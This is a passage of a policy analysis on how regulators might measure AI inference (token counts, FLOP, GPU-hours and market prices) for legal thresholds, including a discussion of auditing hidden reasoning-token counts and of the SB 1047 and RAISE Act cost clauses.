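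Customers have already seen this effect in their bills. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined usage that had shifted from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token was the same, but costs rose by 12% to 27% except on short prompts. The tokenizer may not explain all of the increase, because Anthropic also warned that Opus 4.7 generates more reasoning at higher effort settings. A regulator with only the billed token count couldn't separate the two causes.

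### Characters and bytes as a common unit

Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers usually measure text in units that don't depend on the tokenizer, such as letters or bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the practice to Claude Shannon, who measured the information in English in bits per letter in 1951. A regulator could similarly publish a reference text and convert each model's token count based on how many tokens its tokenizer uses for that text. By Serval's counts, 100,000 Claude tokens of English news would convert to about 63,000 tokens on the other tokenizers.

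The conversion is possible even when the tokenizer is secret, though it takes some care. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Gemini because they have no public tokenizer. Serval counted Claude's tokens by sending 7,991 requests to Anthropic's free token-counting service and subtracting 7 tokens of overhead from each result. An earlier draft subtracted 8, which made the count for every sentence one token too low. Anthropic describes the service's counts as estimates, so a legal threshold would need firmer counts from the company.

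The choice between characters and bytes matters mainly when comparing text in different languages. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi or Tamil character takes three, so a byte count penalises some scripts. Character counts aren't neutral either. The French translations in Serval's test set were 18% longer than the English originals. A rule could avoid most of these differences by testing every model in English.

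Hidden reasoning is harder to measure because an outsider can't convert a token count into characters without knowing what sort of text the tokens encode. Roberts and colleagues found that essays have about 25% more characters per token than technical papers, and that the ratio differs nearly tenfold between emojis and essays or code. A model's hidden reasoning might mix English with formulas, code and its own abbreviations, in proportions that only the provider can see. The provider could count the characters itself, but the regulator would then rely on the provider for that number too.

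Converting token counts to characters also hides a difference in computation. A model runs once for every output token, however many characters the token holds, so a model that splits text into smaller tokens runs more times to write the same page. Character counts are better for comparing how much text two models wrote, but the original token counts are a closer, though still very rough, measure of how much computation they did.

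### Equal counts, unequal work

Suppose two models share a tokenizer and each generates 100,000 tokens on a task. One has 10 billion active parameters and the other has 500 billion. At about two operations per active parameter per token, the basic computation is:

Smaller model: 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP

Larger model: 2 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

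The token count is the same for both models, although the larger one did fifty times as much computation. A 60% difference between tokenizers is minor by comparison, and correcting for it would leave the main error in place.

Output token counts also distort cost because the cost per token depends on how busy the server is. Aun and colleagues calculated that an output token from one small model costs 22.5 times as much when the chip handles a single request as when it handles 70 together. They also simulated five customers sharing four models and divided each customer's share of the bill by its share of the hardware's time. When customers were billed by token count alone, this ratio was 7.36 times as high for the most overcharged customer as for the most undercharged one.

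These results weaken the main advantage of a token count, which is that a regulator can use it without knowing a model's size. Without that information, the regulator has to count tokens from small and large models equally. Regulators can correct for size in most open-weight models because the number of active parameters is published, but closed developers often keep that number secret.

### Checking a count of hidden tokens

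A second laboratory can check an open-weight model's token count by repeating the test with the same weights and settings. When a closed model's reasoning is hidden, outsiders must rely on the count in the provider's usage record.

In *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers found what looks like a serious error in that figure. One of them, who runs chess games between language models, asked GPT-5.6 for a single move and got a four-character answer. The usage record showed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens. At $15 per million, that comes to about $7 for a move that should have cost 32 cents. The customer found that the reported tokens multiplied by the list price matched the account's charges to a tenth of a cent, so OpenAI evidently billed for the inflated number.

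The customers also worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in blocks, and the counter seemed to add the running total again after every block, on top of the correct sum. In one test, a model produced 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven blocks and a four-token answer. With this error, the reported count would be 18,124, which matched the record. OpenAI's staff asked for the request details and escalated the report.

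A contradiction between two fields in the same record exposed the problem. If both fields had been too high by the same factor, the customers would have had little evidence of the error. An honest mistake of this size could also determine whether a model is covered. If a rule covers only models that use fewer than a certain number of tokens per task, a model that used 21,000 tokens might escape it because its provider reported 467,000.

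Researchers have proposed ways to audit counts of hidden reasoning tokens. PALACE, described in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), predicts the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, without seeing the reasoning. Auditors could use this estimate to flag a very implausible count, but it is less likely to settle a close case because the amount of reasoning varies greatly with the problem and the effort setting.

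*CoIn* (2025) needs more cooperation, since it only works if the provider takes part. A trusted auditor uses a hash tree of the hidden tokens' digital fingerprints to check the number of tokens, then tests whether their content is relevant to the question. Changing any fingerprint in the tree also changes a summary value at the top. In experiments, CoIn detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can defeat three recent auditing methods, and concludes that stronger guarantees would have to tie the count to independently verifiable evidence of the computation.

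An accurate count can also mislead. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could make a model generate reasoning that doesn't improve the answer, and that publishing the reasoning wouldn't prevent this. A service that runs agents could likewise add unnecessary calls to the model.

The auditing research assumes that providers want to overcount tokens because they charge by the token. But if duties apply above a total number of tokens, a provider would want to report a low figure to the regulator and a high one to its customers, and an inspector could compare the two. An affordability rule lacks this safeguard because a high count would both raise the provider's revenue and help the model avoid regulation.

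A regulator has options that customers lack. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning with each response, for the customer's program to send back on the next turn, and OpenAI does something similar in some modes. A regulator could run the reference task through an ordinary account, keep the encrypted copies, and require the provider to decrypt a random sample under supervision and count the tokens. The provider would have committed to the text before it knew which responses the regulator would pick. Aun and colleagues propose separate meters at the entrance to the service and inside the software that runs the model, with token counts that must match exactly. Both meters would belong to the operator, though, so an inspector would need access to its systems. These checks could catch mistakes and crude fraud, but they couldn't show that all the reasoning was necessary.

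### Which rules can use a token count

A token count is most useful when the drafter restates a total-spending rule as a rule about total use. If the purpose is to identify services that very many people depend on, the threshold can be a round figure in the trillions of tokens a year, and tokenizer differences of 20% or even 60% will affect few cases. Providers and companies that host open-weight models for others already have the totals, but these would omit use on private hardware. The total also wouldn't show how much computing power a service consumes, because computing power per token can vary fiftyfold.

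A token count is not enough to apply a per-token rule, which also requires the cost of each token. Tokenizers distort this rule too. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens. A rival that charged the same for the same English text, but used one of the coarser tokenizers in Serval's test, would have had to list a price of about $79 per million, so a $60 threshold would cover the rival but not Claude.

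An affordability rule can use output tokens as a record and a spending limit, but not as the threshold itself. In the made-up comparison of the three rules, the large model needed an average of 400,000 output tokens for each success at the dangerous task, and the small, persistent model needed 20 million. A rule covering models that need fewer than a million tokens per success would include the large model and exempt the small one, even though the small one costs half as much per success. To avoid this, the drafter has to multiply the token count by the computation or price per token, either of which reflects the model's size.

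## Count the computation

Counting the operations behind each token measures inference in the same unit that legislators already use for training thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that US and EU regulators consider inference compute when applying those thresholds. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the compute-optimal amount for inference usually lets a developer reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. To follow this advice, regulators would need a method of counting operations that works the same way for every model.

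### Two operations per active parameter

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying numbers by its weights. To process one token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per active parameter, so the basic estimate for a response is:

FLOP for a response ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

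A model with 70 billion active parameters performs 2 × 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. A 10,000-token response takes 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP.

DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) divides this estimate by the share of answers that are correct, and uses the result to compare small models that read images. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens per response on average and got 70.4% right, so each correct answer took 14.58 trillion FLOP. DatologyAI's own model of the same size answered in about 30 tokens and got 69.1% right, at 0.41 trillion FLOP per correct answer. The two models use the same amount of computation per token, so nearly all of the 35-fold difference comes from the length of their answers.

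The estimate also corrects the ranking of the two made-up models that a token count put in the wrong order. Suppose the small, persistent model, which needed 20 million output tokens per success, has 5 billion active parameters, and the large one, which needed 400,000, has 500 billion:

Small model: 2 × (5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per success

Large model: 2 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per success

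Measured this way, the small model needs half as much as the large one, which matches the comparison in dollars.

### Add the input and attention

The model also performs two operations per active parameter for each input token. Attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it, adds computation that grows with the length of that text.

A model consists of layers that process each token in turn. In a layer with full attention, the model compares the current token with every earlier token, then combines information from those tokens according to how relevant they are. If the attention width (the number of values used in the comparison) is *d*, comparing the current token with one earlier token takes about *d* multiplications and *d* additions. Combining the information takes the same again. Across all layers, the total is:

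Attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × layers × attention width × context length

The context length is the number of tokens the model has already read or written. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, attention takes 4 × 80 × 8,192 × 100,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token at a context length of 100,000. Adding the 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP from the parameters gives 4.0 × 10<sup>11</sup>, nearly three times the computation for a token at the start of a conversation. Attention and the parameters require equal computation at about 53,000 tokens of context.

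The context grows as the model reads a prompt, so on average, a token has half the prompt before it. The operations for a 100,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token response are as follows.

| | From parameters | From attention | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the prompt | 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Writing the response | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
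| Both | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The basic estimate counts only the output and the parameters, and gives 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for this request, less than a twentieth of the total. DatologyAI's paper leaves out attention and describes its formula as a rough lower bound for models unlike the small ones tested in it.

Leaving attention out can also rank models incorrectly, because attention makes up a larger share of the computation in small models. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples its parameters but only doubles its attention computation. Suppose the small model in the made-up comparison has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the large one has 120 layers and a width of 16,384, and both use full attention over an average of 100,000 tokens. The small model then needs more computation per success, at 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP compared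 with 7.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the large one. A rule for long tasks therefore has to include attention, even though that makes the formula harder to apply.

### Designs and shortcuts that change the count

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of each layer into blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, its parameters account for about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Using the total parameter count in the formula would overstate this twentyfold. A single figure for active parameters may not be enough either, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses twice as many for each token it generates as for each input token.

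Developers have also moved away from full attention. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use it in only one layer out of four. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that would cut the attention term at 100,000 tokens from 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> to about 0.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, plus a smaller amount for the other layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have layers that attend only to a fixed window of recent text, so the computation per token in those layers stops growing once the text fills the window. GLM-5.3-Flash uses sparse attention, which can reach the whole context but does less computation on it. A statute that prescribed the full-attention formula would overstate the computation of all these models, so it would be better to require a count based on each model's actual architecture.

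Caching reduces the computation needed to reread earlier text. The agent described earlier made the model read 1,275,000 tokens over 50 calls. On the 70-billion-parameter model with full attention, reprocessing the whole history at every call would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. If caching lets the server process each token only once, the reading takes about 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reported that the cache supplied more than 95% of the reusable text in its agentic coding benchmark.

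The saving from caching depends on how the operator runs its servers. A host that clears its cache quickly would perform many more operations than another host running the same weights on the same task. A regulator could remove this difference by counting each token of history as processed once, even if the server processed it again, and adding the operations used to compute later tokens' attention to it.

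Speculative decoding, by contrast, uses more operations to save time. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) notes that this preserves the large model's exact output distribution. Suppose a draft model with 1 billion parameters guesses four tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model processes five positions to check them, and each round yields three usable tokens on average. The round takes about 7.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, or 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per usable token, around 70% more than ordinary generation.

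It makes sense to leave the rejected guesses out of the count because, unlike discarded attempts at a task, they only speed up an answer the large model would have produced anyway. Applying the formula only to the tokens the large model delivers, and ignoring the draft model, gives the same result whether or not the provider uses this technique.

Lower numerical precision leaves the number of operations unchanged. Storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 means the chip has less data to move and can do the arithmetic faster, but each parameter still takes part in two operations. Lower precision may make the model's answers worse, so testers should use the precision at which the provider runs the model.

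Precision does affect how a rule should be worded. The EU AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the revoked US executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations", as Pistillo and Villalobos quote it. Some low-precision models do most of their arithmetic on integers. A company running one could argue that most of its operations fell outside the European definition, so a rule on inference should count both integer and floating-point operations.

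### Equal operations can take unequal hardware time

With these conventions, the FLOP count for a given model and task is the same whoever runs it. Hardware time also depends on the installation, mainly because generation speed is often limited by how fast the hardware can read from memory.

Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 GB of memory and can read 8 terabytes from it per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At 4-bit precision it can perform up to 9,000 trillion operations per second. Suppose one chip runs the 70-billion-parameter model with four bits per parameter, so the weights occupy 35 GB. The chip has to read all 35 GB to produce each token, which takes 4.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take about 0.016 milliseconds at full speed, so a chip serving one person does no arithmetic most of the time.

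If the chip serves 50 people at once, each reading of the weights produces 50 tokens. Long contexts make this sharing harder, because each request's stored intermediate results also take up memory and the chip has to read them at every step. If the model stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, a request with 100,000 tokens of context needs about 16 GB, and only eight such requests fit in memory alongside the weights.

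| Requests running together on one B200 | FLOP per output token | GPU-hours per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 short request | 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.2 |
| 50 short requests | 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.024 |
| 8 requests with 100,000 tokens of context each | 4.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.72 |

These are ideal figures, which assume that the chip reads memory at full speed and that a short request stores almost nothing. Even so, a token in the first row takes fifty times as much GPU time as one in the second, for the same number of operations. Moving from short requests to long ones raises the operations about threefold but the GPU time thirtyfold, so even a FLOP count that includes attention greatly understates how much hardware long tasks occupy.

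Customers' demands for speed also affect how many requests a provider can combine in a batch. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* observes that some buyers need a token every seven milliseconds, while others mainly want a low price. A provider serving the first group has to run smaller batches, so it uses more GPU-hours to produce the same number of tokens.

A regulator measuring hardware time should do so under realistic conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and chips, allows cache reuse and speculative decoding in its AA-AgentPerf benchmark because providers use both in production. It also checks accuracy so that a system can't score better by giving worse answers. But even a realistic measurement applies to one installation at one level of demand, so GPU-hours are a weak basis for comparing models. They are more useful for measuring the total computing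 power a company devotes to inference.

### GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Some chips do much more computation in an hour than others, so a company that uses several kinds has to convert its hours to a common unit before adding them up. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a logging scheme that would produce such a total. It is meant to let outsiders verify that a company has moved computing power away from research that makes its models more capable, but the same records could support a rule on inference. Each company would log every workload's type, kind of chip, time window and GPU-hours. Entries for inference would also record the model, the requesting account and the token count. The company would then convert the hours to H100-equivalents,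 estimate how much of its hardware was idle, and publish a breakdown with its conversion ratios, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the breakdown.

The logs would include a company's internal inference, such as its own coding agents and evaluations. A total-spending rule would need to count this inference, which does not appear on customers' bills. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe the proposal as a quick attempt and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

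The conversion itself needs care. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, converted chips by processing performance and called this a strong proxy for inference compute as well as training compute. On that basis, the total for a fleet is:

H100-equivalent hours = sum of (GPU-hours × chip's arithmetic speed ÷ H100's arithmetic speed)

This formula is hard to apply to Nvidia's H200, because an H200-hour counts as one H100-equivalent hour by arithmetic speed but as 1.4 by memory speed, which usually matters more for generation. *GPU Compute vs Memory Bandwidth* (Narahari, 2026) gives the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed as 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 206 for the H200. SemiAnalysis lists their memory speeds as 3.35 and 4.8 terabytes per second. Multiplying each chip's ratio by its memory speed gives about 990 trillion operations per second for both.

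The difference grows as chipmakers adapt their products to inference. Li (2026) found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic work by the end of the year, and a threshold fixed in H100-equivalent hours would have allowed a proportional increase in work. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips, so it is a better starting point for converting inference hours.

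No single ratio will suit every chip. Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into their processors, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual bandwidth figures, which describe separate memory, don't fit such designs. Equal totals can also hide very different mixes of chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with around 300,000 frontier chips and the other with perhaps 50,000 and many weaker ones. A regulator should publish the conversion ratios itself and keep the raw GPU-hours by chip type, so that it can recalculate old totals when the ratios change.

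Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's total computing capacity without its logs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's annual power figures into chip counts, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. The result covers everything the company does, so it can't show how much computation went to inference or to a particular model.

### Who can supply each number

The formulas need information that different parties hold.

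| Input | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | Anyone, from the published design | The developer and partners that run the model |
| Layers, attention width and type of attention | Anyone, from the published design | The developer and partners that run the model |
| Input and output tokens | Whoever runs the model | The provider; customers see the billed counts |
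| Chip type, batch size and GPU-hours | Whoever runs the model | The provider |

Researchers who can't get these figures for a closed model often have to use another unit. Si and colleagues built a system that starts a maths problem with a small model and can hand later steps to a larger one. They counted FLOP when both were open Qwen models, but measured API charges when the larger one was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

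With the two open models, the system scored 94.5% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 94.6% for the larger model alone. It used less than half the computation. A service that divides work this way has no single number of active parameters, so its provider would have to apply the formula to each model's tokens separately and add up the results.

The simplest solution for closed models is for developers to disclose the active parameters and attention design to the regulator in confidence. An inspector could then compare the disclosure with a workload log. Suppose a developer claims 70 billion active parameters for a model that processed 10 billion tokens, excluding cached tokens. That requires at least 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which would take a B200 about 43 hours at its 4-bit peak. If the log showed only 30 B200-hours, the claimed size or the token count would have to be wrong.

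This check detects exaggeration better than understatement, because a small model running inefficiently can take as long as a large one running efficiently. Exaggeration is the greater worry under an affordability rule, as it is with token counts. But chips rarely come close to peak speed during generation. In the B200 example, even the batch of 50 short requests ran at less than a fifth of peak speed, so a developer could claim that a model is several times its real size without contradicting the log. The regulator would need to inspect the model's files to be sure of its size.

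### Estimating a closed model's size from outside

If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can look for clues in the model's responses. In 2024, researchers used detailed probabilities from providers' services to recover the hidden dimension of closed models (the width of their internal representation of text). Providers then restricted access to those probabilities.

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that some architectural properties can still be estimated using only the probability of each generated token and the response time. They tested their method on 32 open models whose true sizes they knew. Their estimates of hidden dimension were off by 23% on average; four were exact and 12 were within 10%. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of total parameters were off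 by about 53% on average, even when they had an accurate figure for hidden dimension.

Such estimates are also expensive. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At GPT-6 Sol's list prices, that many tokens would cost between $400,000 and $2 million, depending on how many were output tokens.

A cheaper way to estimate a model's size is to measure how much text it has memorised. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models predict the next word in well-known works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, since larger models can memorise more. On 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, a formula based on these predictions explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of model size. A separate test of which of two models is larger had precision and recall of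 around 90%. For all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, the method gave a valid lower bound on total parameters. Nikolić then applied it to 21 closed models, whose true sizes outsiders can't check. The method assumes that developers aren't trying to hide how much their models have memorised, but they might start to if legal duties depended on the estimates.

Both methods estimate total parameters, but the FLOP formula uses active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters might use 30 billion or 300 billion of them per token, a tenfold difference in computation. A regulator couldn't determine which from a lower bound on the total.

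Attention is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI measured how long closed models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. On its fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delayed GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.07 seconds at a context of 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds at a million. This increase suggests that the model uses a substantial amount of full attention. The delay for Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at 0.13 seconds, and Claude Opus 5's results were too noisy to support a conclusion. These timings show how quickly the work grows with context, but converting them into FLOP requires knowing the hardware and how busy it was.

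For a 70-billion-parameter model, an average error of 53% would mean an estimate of about 33 billion or 107 billion parameters. That is accurate enough to tell a very small model from a very large one, and a regulator could use it to decide which developers to question first. It is too imprecise to establish that a closed model has crossed a FLOP threshold, unless the model is many times over the threshold.

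## Convert inference into money

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a closed model's work without knowing the model's size by multiplying the token counts on the bill by the published prices, as Adeyemi and colleagues did for the closed models in their tests. The dollar figure also roughly reflects size, because providers usually charge more per token for larger models. But a statute that refers only to "cost" could mean any of four sums, which can differ severalfold for the same weights.

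### Four sums a statute might mean

The *list-price cost* is what a customer would pay the developer at its published rates:

List-price cost = fresh input tokens × fresh-input price + cached input tokens × cached-input price + output tokens × output price + tool fees

The *market-average cost* uses the same formula, but replaces each of the developer's prices with an average across the companies that host the model:

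Average price = sum over hosts of (host's price × host's weight), where the weights add up to 1

This matters mostly for open-weight models, which can have many hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports 23 hosts for one family of DeepSeek models in data from late 2025. If only the developer sells a closed model, the market average is the list price.

The *rental cost* is what it would take to rent the hardware and run the model on it:

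Rental cost per million tokens = GPUs × hourly rent per GPU × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens produced per hour

The *serving cost* is what the provider itself spends:

Serving cost per million tokens = (hardware cost for the period + electricity + operation) ÷ millions of tokens produced in the period

The hardware cost for the period is that period's share of the purchase price, spread over the equipment's useful life, or the rent if the provider doesn't own its chips. If the machines are also used for other work, the provider has to decide how much of the spending to attribute to the model.

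Owning chips can be much cheaper than renting them. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft with figures for several open-weight models, gives $20 an hour as the rent for eight Nvidia A100 chips running a compressed version of DeepSeek V3.2. It puts the purchase price of a server for that version at $150,000 to $200,000, or about $4.30 to $5.70 an hour over four years of continuous use. Electricity, staff and idle time would narrow the gap, but only the owner knows by how much. A regulator needs the provider's accounts to find the serving cost, but it can look up or estimate the other three sums. It can't infer serving cost from the list price, because providers can set that price well above or below cost for commercial reasons.

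### The rental price depends on utilisation

Suppose a company rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, so the machine costs $24 an hour. If it generates 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour:

$24 ÷ 3.6 = $6.67 per million tokens

At 5,000 tokens a second, it produces 18 million:

$24 ÷ 18 = $1.33 per million tokens

The model, chips and rent are the same in both cases, but a threshold of $3 per million tokens would separate them. Idle time raises the cost per token just as low speed does. A machine that can generate 5,000 tokens a second but has requests to answer only a fifth of the time also costs $6.67 per million tokens, because the rent continues while it is idle.

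The range can be even wider. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on one B200 chip, a million output tokens took 1.2 GPU-hours with one short request at a time and 0.024 with 50 together. At the draft's figure of $74 an hour for eight B200s, or $9.25 per chip, the million tokens would cost $11.10 in the first case and $0.22 in the second.

Hosts can charge low prices because they combine many customers' requests. According to the draft, Google's Vertex service charged $1.68 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V3.2, and eight H100 chips, which can run an 8-bit version of the model, rented for $36 an hour. Ignoring Google's separate charge for input, someone renting those chips would have to generate about 21 million tokens an hour, or 6,000 a second, to match Google's output price, far more than one person working on one task would generate.

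A rule based on rental cost has to specify the number of simultaneous requests, the length of the prompts and the share of time the machine is busy. An affordability rule, which covers models that can complete a dangerous task cheaply, would be misleading if it used only one private user's rental cost when a host sells the same work for much less. But a host can log or block requests, so a person who wants to avoid being noticed may have to pay the higher rental cost.

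### The market-price clause in SB 1047

California nearly enacted a threshold based on market prices. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered a model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate that cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A second test applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

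The governor vetoed the bill, but the following year New York's legislature passed a similar, somewhat more precise clause in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act.

| Question | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which date? | Start of training | Start of training |
| Which market? | Cloud compute, no region given | Cloud compute in the United States |
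| Which prices? | Average market prices | Average published market prices |
| Who assesses the cost? | The developer, reasonably | Whoever does the training, reasonably |
| Which computation? | Training the model | The final training run |
| Which cloud companies and contracts? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How to average? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the dollar figure change? | Yearly, with California's consumer prices | No |

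The original bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953*, did not include the words "published" or "final training run", which were added late. "Published" rules out confidential discounts, which outsiders couldn't check. "Final training run" simplifies the count but leaves out failed runs and experiments.

Both clauses use a notional price instead of a company's actual spending. This is sensible because companies that own their chips, rent them or get a discount from an investor would all calculate about the same cost for the same training run, provided they agreed on the market price.

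The bills did little to settle which price to use. Suppose a training run takes 30 million hours on H100 chips. At $3 an hour, it costs $90 million and falls below California's threshold. At $4.50, the rate implied by the draft's $36 for eight chips, it costs $135 million and is well above the threshold. A developer could plausibly defend either figure, because cloud companies charge different rates for short rentals and long commitments, and neither bill specified which to use. SB 1047 also used a slightly different pricing date for penalties, which it capped at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It based that cost on prices "at the time of training", which could be ambiguous for a run lasting several months.

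Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have produced better evidence of market prices. The March 2024 version had no dollar test, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a committee analysis. But it required companies that sold access to covered models or operated large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that by June the bill had both the schedule and the dollar test. The bill that passed in August kept the dollar test but dropped the schedule, so developers would have had to calculate average market prices without it.

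The final bill also required a model to exceed both the computation and cost thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a model just over the computation threshold would have cost too little to be covered. Casper and colleagues recommend covering models that exceed either threshold. They would let developers estimate costs when exact figures aren't available, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset, but would require an itemised report justifying each estimate. Regulators could publish acceptable methods and margins of error, which would have filled most of the gaps in SB 1047.

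No developer has had to apply either clause. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with the compute-cost test still in the text, but had already agreed with legislative leaders to replace it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment replaced that test with the one based on $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

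### From the price of training to the price of inference

SB 1047 priced only training, but a drafter can use the same method for an inference threshold by specifying a date, a market and an assessor, then applying a notional price to everyone. The date, market and assessor all need to be different for inference.

Unlike training, inference has no start date, so a rule has to specify which prices to use. It could use the price on the day of the model's release, on the day of the test or over the previous quarter. The release date gives developers more certainty, but a later date is better for an affordability rule, because prices fall and the rule is about what people can afford now.

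Cloud prices are also in the wrong unit for inference. They are quoted per chip-hour, which is enough for training because the developer knows how many chip-hours the run will take. For inference, the regulator needs a price per token or per task, and converting chip-hours into tokens again requires knowing utilisation. Hosts' token prices avoid this problem because each host has already made the conversion for its own machines.

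Under SB 1047, developers assessed the cost themselves. But the developer of an open-weight model may not run it as a service, and so may know no more about its running cost than anyone else. A developer near the threshold would also gain from a high estimate under an affordability rule, whereas under SB 1047 it gained from a low one. The regulator should therefore publish the prices, or at least name the source that developers must use.

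### Hosts charge different prices for the same model

The choice of source makes a large difference. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent identical tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models through a service that connects customers to many hosts. The set of hosts varied a little from task to task, so some results are ranges.

| Model | Hosts compared | Highest price as a multiple of the lowest |
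| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9–11 | 4.8–6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4–5 | 1.9–2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6–7 | 1.8–2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4 | 1.5 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the spread may differ for newer ones. Li and colleagues found that list prices for many models cluster near an official price, which may help explain why DeepSeek's spread is narrower than that of the two older Llama models. Even so, in their data, sending requests for Qwen3-32B to suitable hosts cost 37.8% less than buying directly from the official service, although they did not check that the answers were equally good.

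That check is important because some hosts run a model badly. He et al. found that higher prices went with faster responses but had almost no relationship with accuracy. The same Llama 3.3 70B model solved between 40% and 75% of multi-step maths problems, depending on the host. The cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best host in 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task. A regulator that took the lowest price could be pricing a service that can't do the task.

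### Which hosts, and what kind of average

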